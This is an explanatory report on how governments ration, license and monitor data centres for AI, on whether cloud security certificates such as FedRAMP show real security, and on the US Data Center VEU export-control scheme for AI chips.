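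DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that in May 2026 data centres with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection in New York, and that more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025. In June the state legislature passed a stricter measure, a one-year moratorium that would start at 20 megawatts, though the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it (*Governor Hochul signs executive order imposing one year moratorium*, 2026).

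New York's pause on new hyperscale data centres has large gaps. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* notes that the pause does not cover projects whose state applications were already complete, and that towns can still issue their own permits. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are also exempt, including those of Empire AI, a research consortium.

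A government can also limit data centres through access to the grid, since a building permit is of little use without electricity. Denmark gives data centres low priority for connections. Malaysia relies partly on price. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 50 will have to pay for all 100. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) adds that the government wants to stop operators from reserving power they may not need for one to three years.

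### Does rationing just move construction elsewhere?

Opponents of rationing argue that companies will build the same data centres elsewhere. The best evidence comes from Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025) attributes Johor's data centre boom partly to Singapore's moratorium, along with cheap land and labour. In January 2025, Johor had 22 data centres running, eight under construction and more than 30 planned.

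Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by November 2026, and 55 of them were running. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that projects with a secured electricity supply total 12.3 gigawatts. Singapore's entire data centre capacity is about 1.6 gigawatts.

Singapore's rationing probably did not cause most of this growth. If each of the 16 or so losing bids in the 2026 competition was also for 50 megawatts, Singapore turned away about 800 megawatts, or less than 7% of the Malaysian total. It could have turned away more demand than this, because a company that wanted a much larger site had no reason to apply for a share of 200 megawatts. But demand for AI computing has grown so quickly since 2022 that Johor would probably have boomed anyway, though somewhat less.

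There is less evidence from the United States. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, told The Business Times that Malaysia could benefit if restrictions at home lead large American cloud companies to build abroad. This is a forecast, and New York's pause is too recent to test it.

Whether displacement matters depends on the purpose of the rationing. Singapore wants to keep scarce land and power for the most valuable uses, and it achieves that even if every losing bidder goes to Johor. When members of parliament asked in October whether stricter rules would drive investment to rivals, the minister Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore could not simply aim for more capacity and had to get more value from what it hosted, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*.

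Rationing data centres helps the climate much less if they move elsewhere. Only about a quarter of Malaysia's power came from renewable sources in early 2025. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* reports an official forecast that data centres will account for 11% of the country's power demand in 2027 and 21% in 2050. Total demand should more than double over the same period, so demand from data centres would roughly quadruple, from about 2.5 gigawatts to 10.5.

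Companies also have fewer places to build when neighbouring countries restrict new data centres. Malaysia's environment minister said in January 2025 that the government was becoming more selective about new projects. Thailand froze approvals in 2026 while it worked on national standards, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

An Equinix executive told Koh that cloud and AI applications typically need to run close to the businesses that use them. AI training can run far from users, so a country that rations sites will probably lose training before it loses the machines that answer users' questions.

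### Faster permits for favoured projects

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, every member state where companies are adding capacity would have six months to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Governments would choose the zones based on factors such as grid capacity, room for clean power and storage, network connections and whether anyone nearby could use the waste heat. They would prefer previously developed land.

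Within a zone, the authorities would have 12 months to grant or refuse the permits. One baseline permit would cover most of the usual authorisations, and developers could get information about all of them from a single office. Outside the zones, the European Commission could designate a project as strategic, which would give the authorities 18 months. The project would have to meet at least two of these criteria:

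- It supports essential public services.
- It is highly sustainable or innovative.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of computing power and helps the local economy.

A site with large batteries that help the grid, in a region short of computing power, could qualify regardless of what its customers ran on it.

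In the United States, federal help with permits depends partly on what a data centre is used for. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 on data centre permits defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training, AI inference (running a trained model), simulation or the production of synthetic data. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Any data centre that fits the definition already meets the 100-megawatt test, so the other routes matter mainly for supporting projects that the order also covers, such as power lines and transformers.

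Qualifying projects can receive federal loans or grants, shorter environmental reviews and access to federal land. The order does not replace state and local permits, so a company planning a 120-megawatt AI site in New York could be eligible for faster federal decisions while the state refused to process its application.

### Supervising sites that are running

Singapore is the clearest case where operators will need permission to keep running a data centre as well as to build one. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy, describes two licences, which IMDA will issue.

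Operators in Singapore need a sustainability licence for any data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 3 megawatts. They will have to meet a maximum PUE, which IMDA has yet to set. Large cloud providers need a separate resilience licence, as do operators of data centres of at least 10 megawatts that serve other companies. Holders of the resilience licence must protect their sites, prepare for disasters and report serious interruptions. The ministry cites a cooling failure in October 2023 that disrupted several banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions to fail.

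Both licences apply to existing data centres. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) states that operators will have six months to apply after the law takes effect, and can keep operating while IMDA considers the application. IMDA can later suspend or revoke a licence. For most breaches, it can also fine the company up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

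The licences also let Singapore enforce promises companies make in its competitions. If a winner promised a research partnership or a certain share of green power, IMDA can make that a condition of the licence. The ministry intends to accept existing certificates and audits as evidence where possible, so a voluntary certificate could help an operator meet a legal duty.

EU law imposes duties on operators but does not require a special licence to run a data centre. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year on matters such as energy and water use, renewable power and waste heat reuse. Arthur Cox expects the Commission to use this reporting for a rating scheme, with the first labels in 2027. Governments would also use the indicators to set sustainability requirements in the acceleration zones.

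NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, treats companies that provide data centre services as part of critical infrastructure. Medium-sized and large providers must manage risks to their systems, including physical risks. They must also warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, proposed similar deadlines for data centres of at least 1 megawatt.

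These laws differ in how they treat a company that runs a data centre only for itself. Singapore's resilience licence and NIS2's rules for data centre services exclude these sites, because an outage there would not directly interrupt anyone else's service. The British bill covered them at 10 megawatts or more. An AI developer that trained its own models in its own building could fall outside Singapore's resilience rules however large the building was, but it would still need the sustainability licence.

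### Malaysia's plan to count chips

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs) they import. GPUs are the chips most often used for AI. The government also wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it. Johari later limited the GPU disclosure to chips that fall under US export controls, according to *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026). The digital ministry expects to present a bill in 2027, which may also require operators to report incidents such as flood damage.

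Johari's immediate concern was smuggling. He said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Malaysia has required a permit for such exports since July 2025, but officials can hardly detect missing chips if they do not know how many arrived.

Electricity figures would help only a little. Suppose the site in the earlier example reports 10,000 chips, and each draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle, including its share of the server. If the computing equipment draws 7 megawatts, 3,000 of the chips may have gone abroad, with the other 7,000 all busy. But all 10,000 could equally still be there, with about 4,300 of them idle. The Vanguard USA cites a similar argument from Tom's Hardware, a technology website, and notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect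 sites. Either would be a much better check than electricity figures.

Counting chips also does not identify who uses them. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had promised them confidentiality. Some operators may not know who uses the chips, because they supply only space, power and cooling to a tenant that rents its chips to others.

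Malaysian law may not forbid such use. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, was accused of giving Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes Johari as saying that if the company bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law would justify an investigation. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that after the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix and six other companies, Malaysia decided to advise data centres not to serve them. The planned disclosure law would not by itself turn that advice into a ban.

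### What a limit in megawatts catches

The table applies these rules to two sites, assuming each is in the country in question and rents its chips to other companies. One has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as in the earlier example, and its computing equipment draws 10 megawatts. The other has 750 chips and draws 0.75 megawatts.

| Rule | Where it starts | 10,000 chips | 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's pause on permits | 50 MW | No | No |
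| Faster US federal permits | More than 100 MW of new demand for AI and related work | No | No |
| Singapore's sustainability licence | 3 MW of computing equipment | Yes | No |
| Singapore's resilience licence | 10 MW of computing equipment | Yes | No |
| British bill, as introduced | 1 MW | Yes | No |
| EU energy reporting | 0.5 MW of computing equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia's planned disclosure | No minimum size announced; chips under US control | Yes | Yes |

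The smaller site, with 750 H100s, is roughly at the US licence threshold for serving a Chinese company, but most of the rules based on electricity would not cover it. That is reasonable for rules about the grid, because 750 chips have little effect on it, but it makes them a poor way to find out who is using advanced chips.

At the other end of the scale, a limit of 50 megawatts would catch a site with about 42,000 H100s, assuming the same 20% overhead for cooling and other losses as in the earlier example. It would also catch a video streaming company's site that draws the same power. From the limit alone, the authorities would know that the AI site was large, but not whether it was training a new model or answering questions with an existing one. The limit also becomes looser as chips improve. If a new chip did four times as much computing per unit of electricity, a site just below 50 megawatts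 could do about as much work as a 200-megawatt site does now.

New York does consider use when it grants exemptions, but only in broad terms. A university consortium could train a model at an exempt site while a company had to wait for permission to build a similar one, even if the two models could do the same things. Tech Stories' *S'pore, M'sia just changed the data centre game* (2026) reported in March that Malaysia, by contrast, was restricting new data centres that were not for AI. In Malaysia, as under the American executive order, a plan to train AI at a site makes approval more likely.

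The US government now wants a data centre standard that covers who uses the chips. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that Washington would like Singapore to shape the standard for "trusted AI data centres". The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports his argument that governments need to know who can use a chip from the other side of the world, as well as where it is installed.

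Neither The Straits Times nor CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* reports any criteria for that standard. Singapore published a standard in August that responds to the growth of AI, but it covers cooling chips in hot, humid conditions, according to The Business Times' *Singapore launches liquid cooling standard for data centres in tropical climate*. The new licensing law requires operators to notify IMDA of ownership changes from a threshold of 5%, but the duties the ministry has described do not include identifying who uses the chips. Singapore has offered to help American officials check companies and how they deploy their chips, and its deputy prime minister says the government is reviewing its own monitoring.

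## Does a security certificate show that a cloud service is secure?

A security certificate is fair evidence that a cloud service met a set of requirements when an assessor examined it. It is weaker evidence that the service still meets them, because services change and customers do not always read the provider's later reports. Researchers have hardly studied whether meeting the requirements prevents break-ins to cloud services. The best evidence, from a survey of Israeli companies, suggests that ordinary security measures reduce attacks, but it concerns the measures and not certificates.

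### Did the service meet the requirements?

FedRAMP approved Microsoft's government cloud service GCC High without establishing that it was secure. It ended its first review in October 2023 without receiving the encryption diagrams it wanted. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's John Bergin told FedRAMP in December 2023 that it should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department's chief information officer, supported him. She had authorised the service for her department in 2020, and Microsoft hired her in 2025. Microsoft says her hiring was unconnected to the decisions on GCC High.

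In the summer of 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the many services in GCC High. It found "fundamental" problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, mainly because several agencies already used it. When ProPublica read him the findings, Bergin called them "pretty damning". Microsoft says that it never received them and that it has met the conditions FedRAMP attached to the authorisation.

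The findings show that FedRAMP did not know whether GCC High was secure. They do not show that it is insecure, and ProPublica does not report a break-in to it. FedRAMP put its doubts in a cover report, so an agency would have learned of them by reading the whole package, but not from the word "authorized" alone.

Assessors can also miss what a provider leaves out of its documents. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department bars foreigners from such work unless it grants a waiver, but the security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention these engineers. Microsoft has since ended the practice, and says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020.

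In at least one case, prosecutors allege deliberate deception. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, whom it accuses of misleading agencies about how secure the company's cloud platform was and whether it met FedRAMP's requirements. According to the department, she hid the platform's deficiencies from its assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not accused Accenture of wrongdoing, and the company says it reported the matter itself.

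Congress's auditors at GAO have found weaknesses on the agencies' side too. In 2019 GAO found that none of the four agencies it examined closely had fully implemented key elements of the authorisation process. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reported that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and that one of them used 90 services without FedRAMP approval. The 24 agencies' authorisations then rose from 926 in July 2019 to 1,478 in April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). But some providers told GAO that the assessors were inconsistent, so the same certificate may reflect a stricter test for one service than for another.

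### Does the service still meet them?

Providers with FedRAMP approval must keep sending security reports to the agencies that use their services, but the reports are useful only if someone at the agency reads them. Microsoft stresses this continuing requirement in its account of GCC High, describing authorisation as "an ongoing compliance posture".

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three of the eight. The Transportation Department fully monitored both of its systems, and the State Department fully monitored one. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's reports for its other system. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs, which record who did what on a system. The Small Business Administration gave no evidence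 that it had used tools to look for vulnerabilities.

The sample is too small to show how common this is across the government, and an agency may do work that it cannot document. However, GAO had examined four other agencies in 2023, and none had fully implemented all the practices it checked either. The audits show that several agencies would have been slow to notice a decline in their cloud providers' security, but not that any decline occurred.

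An agency that did notice might have had little power to respond. For three of the eight systems in the 2026 audit, GAO could not find an agreement that fully set out how well the service had to perform, how the agency would measure this and what would happen if the provider fell short.

### The 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service

A service can also meet every requirement and still be open to attack if the requirements omit something important. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft Exchange Online and read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. They read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by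 a panel of US officials and private experts.

When a user logs in to a cloud service, its identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email service then admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make tokens for the accounts they chose without needing passwords. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes as well.

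Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, but stopped altogether that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic way to replace the keys or to warn staff that one was old, so the 2016 key still worked two years after its planned retirement.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in on 16 June 2023, when an alert that the department's security staff had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, so an agency on a cheaper licence could not have set up the same alert. Microsoft had blocked the key by the end of June.

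When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 the company had published a probable explanation, that a crash had left a copy of the key in a file the hackers later reached. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file and admitted this to the board in November. It did not correct its public statement until 12 March 2024, so customers deciding whether to keep trusting the service had incorrect information for six months.

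The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It reached this view partly by comparing Microsoft with other large providers. Google, for example, had redesigned its identity system after hackers attacked the company in 2009. Google tries to record each token in a database when issuing it, so that it can recognise a forged token even if the signature is valid.

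According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had authorised GCC, the version of Microsoft's government cloud that the hackers got into. The board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently include sound management of keys or tokens. A competent and honest assessor could therefore have passed the service while the old key was still valid.

### Do certified organisations suffer fewer attacks?

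The British government says that it does. Its Cyber Essentials certificate covers basic precautions such as updating software and controlling who can use which accounts. In a 2026 press release, the government said that certified organisations had made 92% fewer insurance claims in the previous year, "proving it works". A minister had already quoted the same percentage in October 2024, in the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an older official figure of 80%, which compared organisations that had the same insurance policy.

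These insurance figures do not prove that the certificate works, because careful organisations are more likely to apply for one. Certified organisations are certainly unusual. The Record reported that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations, or fewer than 1%, held the certificate in February 2024. If 1% of careful firms and 12% of careless ones made a claim each year, and only the careful firms were certified, certified firms would make 92% fewer claims even if certification changed nothing. Real firms do not divide so neatly, so the certificate may well account for some of the difference, but the figures cannot show how much.

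DSIT, the British technology ministry, commissioned an evaluation of the scheme in 2023. Some of the results are opinions. For example, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce their costs from a common, unsophisticated attack, but they had paid for the certificate and could not know what would have happened without it.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to address this selection problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies in 2020 and 2021, which asked about 20 security measures and whether the company had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In the raw answers, companies with more measures reported more attacks. But companies often tighten their security after an attack, and those that expect to be targets spend more on it, so this correlation doesn't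 mean that security measures attract hackers.

To separate cause from effect, the researchers looked for something that led companies to adopt more measures but had no other influence on attacks, a method known as instrumental variables. They chose whether a company had fully implemented security guidance that the Israeli government issued in 2017. Their sample was the 993 companies that knew of the guidance:

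| | Number of companies | Average number of measures | Handled an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented the guidance | 384 | 15.8 | 42% |
| Did so partly or not at all | 609 | 14.7 | 49% |

Gandal and colleagues estimated how security measures affected the chance of an attack on the large companies most at risk, after allowing for size, industry and use of the internet. Adopting all six of the most basic measures, such as two-factor login and prompt software updates, cut the estimated chance from 80% to 42%. For a similar group, having 18 of the 20 measures instead of 13 cut it from 81% to 58%.

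These effects are large and depend on a strong assumption. The method essentially attributes the whole difference between 49% and 42% to about one extra security measure. But a company that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably careful in other ways too, perhaps in how it trains its staff, and Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance. If that care also prevented attacks, the true effect of the measures is smaller. However, the survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and a vigilant company would notice more attempts, which would make the measures look less effective than they are.

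Timing made a similar difference in American hospitals. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches, and another in which hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

There is less research on ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate most widely used by cloud providers, and the results are mixed. In 2023, Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard of the Norwegian university NTNU studied the certificate's effect on the technical security of Norway's electricity grid operators. He found a significant improvement for small operators, an inconclusive result for medium-sized ones and signs of a negative effect for large ones. Malliouris and Simpson's *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) used share prices to measure investors' reactions, which were positive for 145 awards of Cyber Essentials and negative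 for 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. These reactions reflect investors' expectations, which may have had more to do with the cost of certification than with the risk of a breach.

Comparisons of this kind are also difficult because some uncertified companies are as secure as certified ones. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of Danish companies, one participant's firm had passed a check against ISO/IEC 27001 but decided not to get the certificate because it was too expensive and customers would think less of a firm that later lost it.

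None of these studies compares certified cloud services with uncertified ones. FedRAMP's new incident reports will not allow this comparison by themselves, because they come only from services in the programme.

### Why the checks fail, and what might help

The provider usually chooses and pays its assessor. One provider told GAO that its assessor alone had cost about $367,000. Accounting firms also earn good income from SOC audits, which report on a provider's controls. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies have these audits, and that they are associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees. Schoenfeld points out that the auditors must follow the same independence rules as for financial accounts.

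The usual remedy is to supervise the assessors, though the provider still pays them. FedRAMP thought that Kratos, one of the firms that assessed Microsoft's GCC High, should have pushed Microsoft harder. It put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors extra training. FedRAMP can therefore put pressure on an assessor, but it has not shown that this pressure produces better assessments.

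An assessment can also leave out the weak part of a system. An assessor of Microsoft's government email would have had little reason to ask about the keys for consumer accounts, which were not supposed to work there. The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed that government experts carry out special reviews of approved services in especially high-impact situations, and that FedRAMP regularly re-examine old approvals. It also wanted the US cyber security agency, CISA, to check every year which protections the major providers use and publish the answers, including any refusal to answer. The board's investigation suggests that a special review can find what an ordinary assessment misses. But the investigation began only after the break-in, and it took seven months and evidence from 20 organisations, which is more than FedRAMP could manage for each of its roughly 660 services.

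Even within the scope, assessors see only a sample. Suppose the company that sells benefit claims software has 1,000 user accounts and should have closed 20 of them. If its assessor checks 25 accounts at random, there is about a 60% chance of missing all 20. The assessor would have to check about 140 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An attacker may need only one such account, and if the company has forgotten only one, a sample of 25 will miss it 97.5% of the time.

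Software can check all 1,000 accounts every hour, which is the idea behind FedRAMP 20x. In the Microsoft case, a program that reported the age of each signing key would have flagged the 2016 key every day from March 2021, but only if someone had thought to check the consumer keys. FedRAMP 20x is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents break-ins.

Random inspections could catch faults that no automated check covers, and a provider could not tidy up just before an unexpected visit. FedRAMP has not tried them on any scale. The closest it has come is a test email sent to every provider's security contact in July 2026, which went unanswered for ten services. This simple test of live services found lapses that the certificates had not revealed, though only in reading email. Some of the Danish companies' customers accept a report from a penetration test, in which specialists try to break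 in, instead of a certificate. The test looks for actual weaknesses, but like a certificate, it describes the service on particular dates, and the company being tested normally pays for it.

A widely used service is hard to refuse. FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High during its review, so the disruption a refusal would cause grew every year. By the end of 2024, a refusal would have disrupted the Justice Department and other agencies, and could have put defence contractors in breach of their contracts. FedRAMP could avoid this by deciding before a service spreads, which should be easier now that companies can apply without an agency already committed to them. If a service is already widespread, FedRAMP could let existing customers stay but bar new ones until the provider supplies the missing evidence. The provider would then lose sales by delaying, whereas Microsoft was able to sell GCC High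 throughout the review.

Liability is meant to deter providers from lying. Since 2021 the Justice Department has threatened to use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, against contractors that misrepresent their security. The criminal case against the former Accenture employee will be an early test of whether prosecutors can prove that someone misled FedRAMP's assessors. The department is in an awkward position because it would also have to decide whether to pursue the providers of its own systems. There is no public sign that it has brought such a case over GCC High. The law also would not help if a provider was honest but reviewers approved its service without understanding it.

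## How did the United States plan to approve foreign data centres for AI chips?

The US government planned to vet the operators of foreign data centres once, in advance, and then let them receive AI chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS, which runs US export controls, opened this scheme, called Data Center Validated End User (VEU), in October 2024 and rewrote it in January 2025 as part of a much larger set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The planned approval was unusually broad, because officials would have examined the building, the security of its computers, the chips and the customers together.

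### The programme of October 2024

BIS already had a VEU programme for buyers in China and India. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to more countries, including most of the Middle East, so a company building data centres there could need a series of licences. According to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), exporters could ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation. The programme was open to sites in any country where exports of these chips required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to Malaysia did not require one at the time, so the site there with 10,000 H100 chips could have bought them without joining.

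An applicant had to supply a great deal of information, which Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the applicant from giving one
- any dealings with organisations on US trade and sanctions blacklists
- the physical and electronic security of each site, and the rules on which staff could enter or log in
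- plans for cyber security, logging, vetting staff and reporting incidents
- the network's design and the companies that provided services to it
- a plan to keep prohibited technology and suppliers out of the supply chain
- a technology control plan, which had to state how much computing power each intended use required.

Officials could have compared an operator's chip order with its technology control plan. For example, if the operator said that a weather service needed 2,000 chips and a bank needed 500, but ordered 10,000, officials could have asked who would use the other 7,500.

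A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, chaired by Commerce, reviewed applications. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists what the committee had to consider, including the operator's record on export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its ability to prevent misuse of its computers, and whether to visit the site before deciding. The committee also considered whether the host government had given assurances that the technology would be safe there. An operator therefore had to persuade the host government to negotiate with the Commerce and State Departments, and even a well-run company could be rejected if those talks failed.

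If the committee agreed, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. The conditions might include barring anyone who worked for a blacklisted organisation, limiting the computing power the operator supplied to countries of concern, and admitting US inspectors. An operator that was refused could still apply for ordinary licences.

Approved operators had to report to BIS every January and July. They had to state which chips they held, when each delivery arrived and who received it. They also had to report how they were using the computing power, who their customers were and what those customers used it for. BIS could check the reports by examining records and visiting sites, but the regulation required only "periodic" reviews and set no minimum number of visits.

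BIS could suspend or revoke an approval, but the conditions attached to particular chips lapsed if those chips no longer needed a licence for the data centre's country.

### Universal and national approvals

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world. BIS published it in the last days of the Biden administration and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes how the rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners could trade the chips among themselves largely without restriction. Exports to about two dozen countries under arms embargoes, including China, remained effectively forbidden. Every other country could receive chips up to a limit.

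BIS then split the VEU approval into two types. A company with its headquarters in one of the 19 listed places could seek a universal approval, which would let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies from countries that were neither listed nor embargoed could seek a national approval, which covered one country at a time. They were eligible only if their government had reached an arrangement with Washington.

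A company with universal approval still had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. If it hired another company to run the chips, that company needed universal approval too. BIS set out the remaining conditions, including 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, in Supplement No. 10, an annex to the export regulations.

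### How BIS measured computing power

The rule limited computing power instead of the number of chips, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates for each chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

AI models run mostly on one operation, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for this operation, in trillions per second. BIS multiplies by 2 to count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied, and BIS uses whichever length gives the highest TPP.

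An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. The round figure of 16,000 comes from this calculation. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works on numbers with fewer bits.

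A site's combined total processing performance (TPP), which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls aggregate TPP, does not account for memory or the connections between chips. Two sites with the same aggregate TPP may therefore take quite different times to train the same model.

### The caps on where companies could put their chips

A company with universal approval could place no more than 25% of its total TPP outside the listed places, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. For example, a Japanese company that owned the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s, or 16 billion TPP, could place at most 250,000 of them outside the listed places and at most 70,000 in any one country there, such as Malaysia. To use the full 25%, it would have to build in at least four such countries.

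American companies faced the same two limits and also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with one million chips could put 500,000 at home, 250,000 in allied countries and 250,000 elsewhere. BIS would check this domestic share each year on 1 February and 1 August.

Percentage limits favour companies that already own many chips. The 10,000-chip site in Malaysia would hold 1% of the Japanese company's total. Under a universal approval, a rival with 50,000 chips could place only 3,500 in Malaysia, and would need to own about 143,000 to fill the same site.

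The smaller company could apply for an ordinary licence instead of universal approval, but ordinary licences counted against an allocation for each country. Hogan Lovells puts this allocation at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H100s, and the Malaysian site would use a fifth of it. BIS would refuse further licences once a country had used up its allocation, but could double the allocation if the country's government gave security assurances. A company with national approval had its own separate allocation in each country.

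A small buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, as long as neither it nor its parent company had its headquarters in an embargoed country.

### Ownership and suppliers

Supplement No. 10 required approved companies, their parents and their subsidiaries to have no ties to the military or military intelligence bodies covered by US export rules. Ties included research agreements, so one subsidiary's agreement could disqualify the whole group. Reviewers would look for Chinese ownership, control or influence using the tests the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information. They would also consider the company's finances, its managers and any record of passing on technology without permission.

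The supplement required companies to report investments and loans from China and other embargoed countries, and BIS would judge whether they mattered. Unlike France's SecNumCloud, it did not set a maximum foreign shareholding. The only exception to the reporting requirement was that companies whose shares traded mainly in one of the listed places could leave out investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $10 billion, the limit would be $1 million, or 0.01%.

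The company also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers, or on equipment that the US telecoms regulator lists as a security risk, such as Huawei's. A telecoms company that ran data centres alongside a mobile network built with Huawei equipment might have had to replace much of the network to qualify.

Companies with no American owners even had to follow the US rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology, as if they were American.

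### Security of the site

The supplement required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the top level of the US federal cloud programme, and nine controls from NIST's catalogue. These include round-the-clock guards at the entrances, tests in which specialists try to get into the building, and a security operations centre. An assessor had to attest every year that the site complied. Few firms would have qualified as assessors, because they had to be recognised by FedRAMP and to have already completed a FedRAMP High certification. BIS would have had the same difficulties with assessors as FedRAMP, but at sites much further from Washington.

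Some of the building requirements came from the Defense Department's criteria for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to detect tampering with the chips and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing them.

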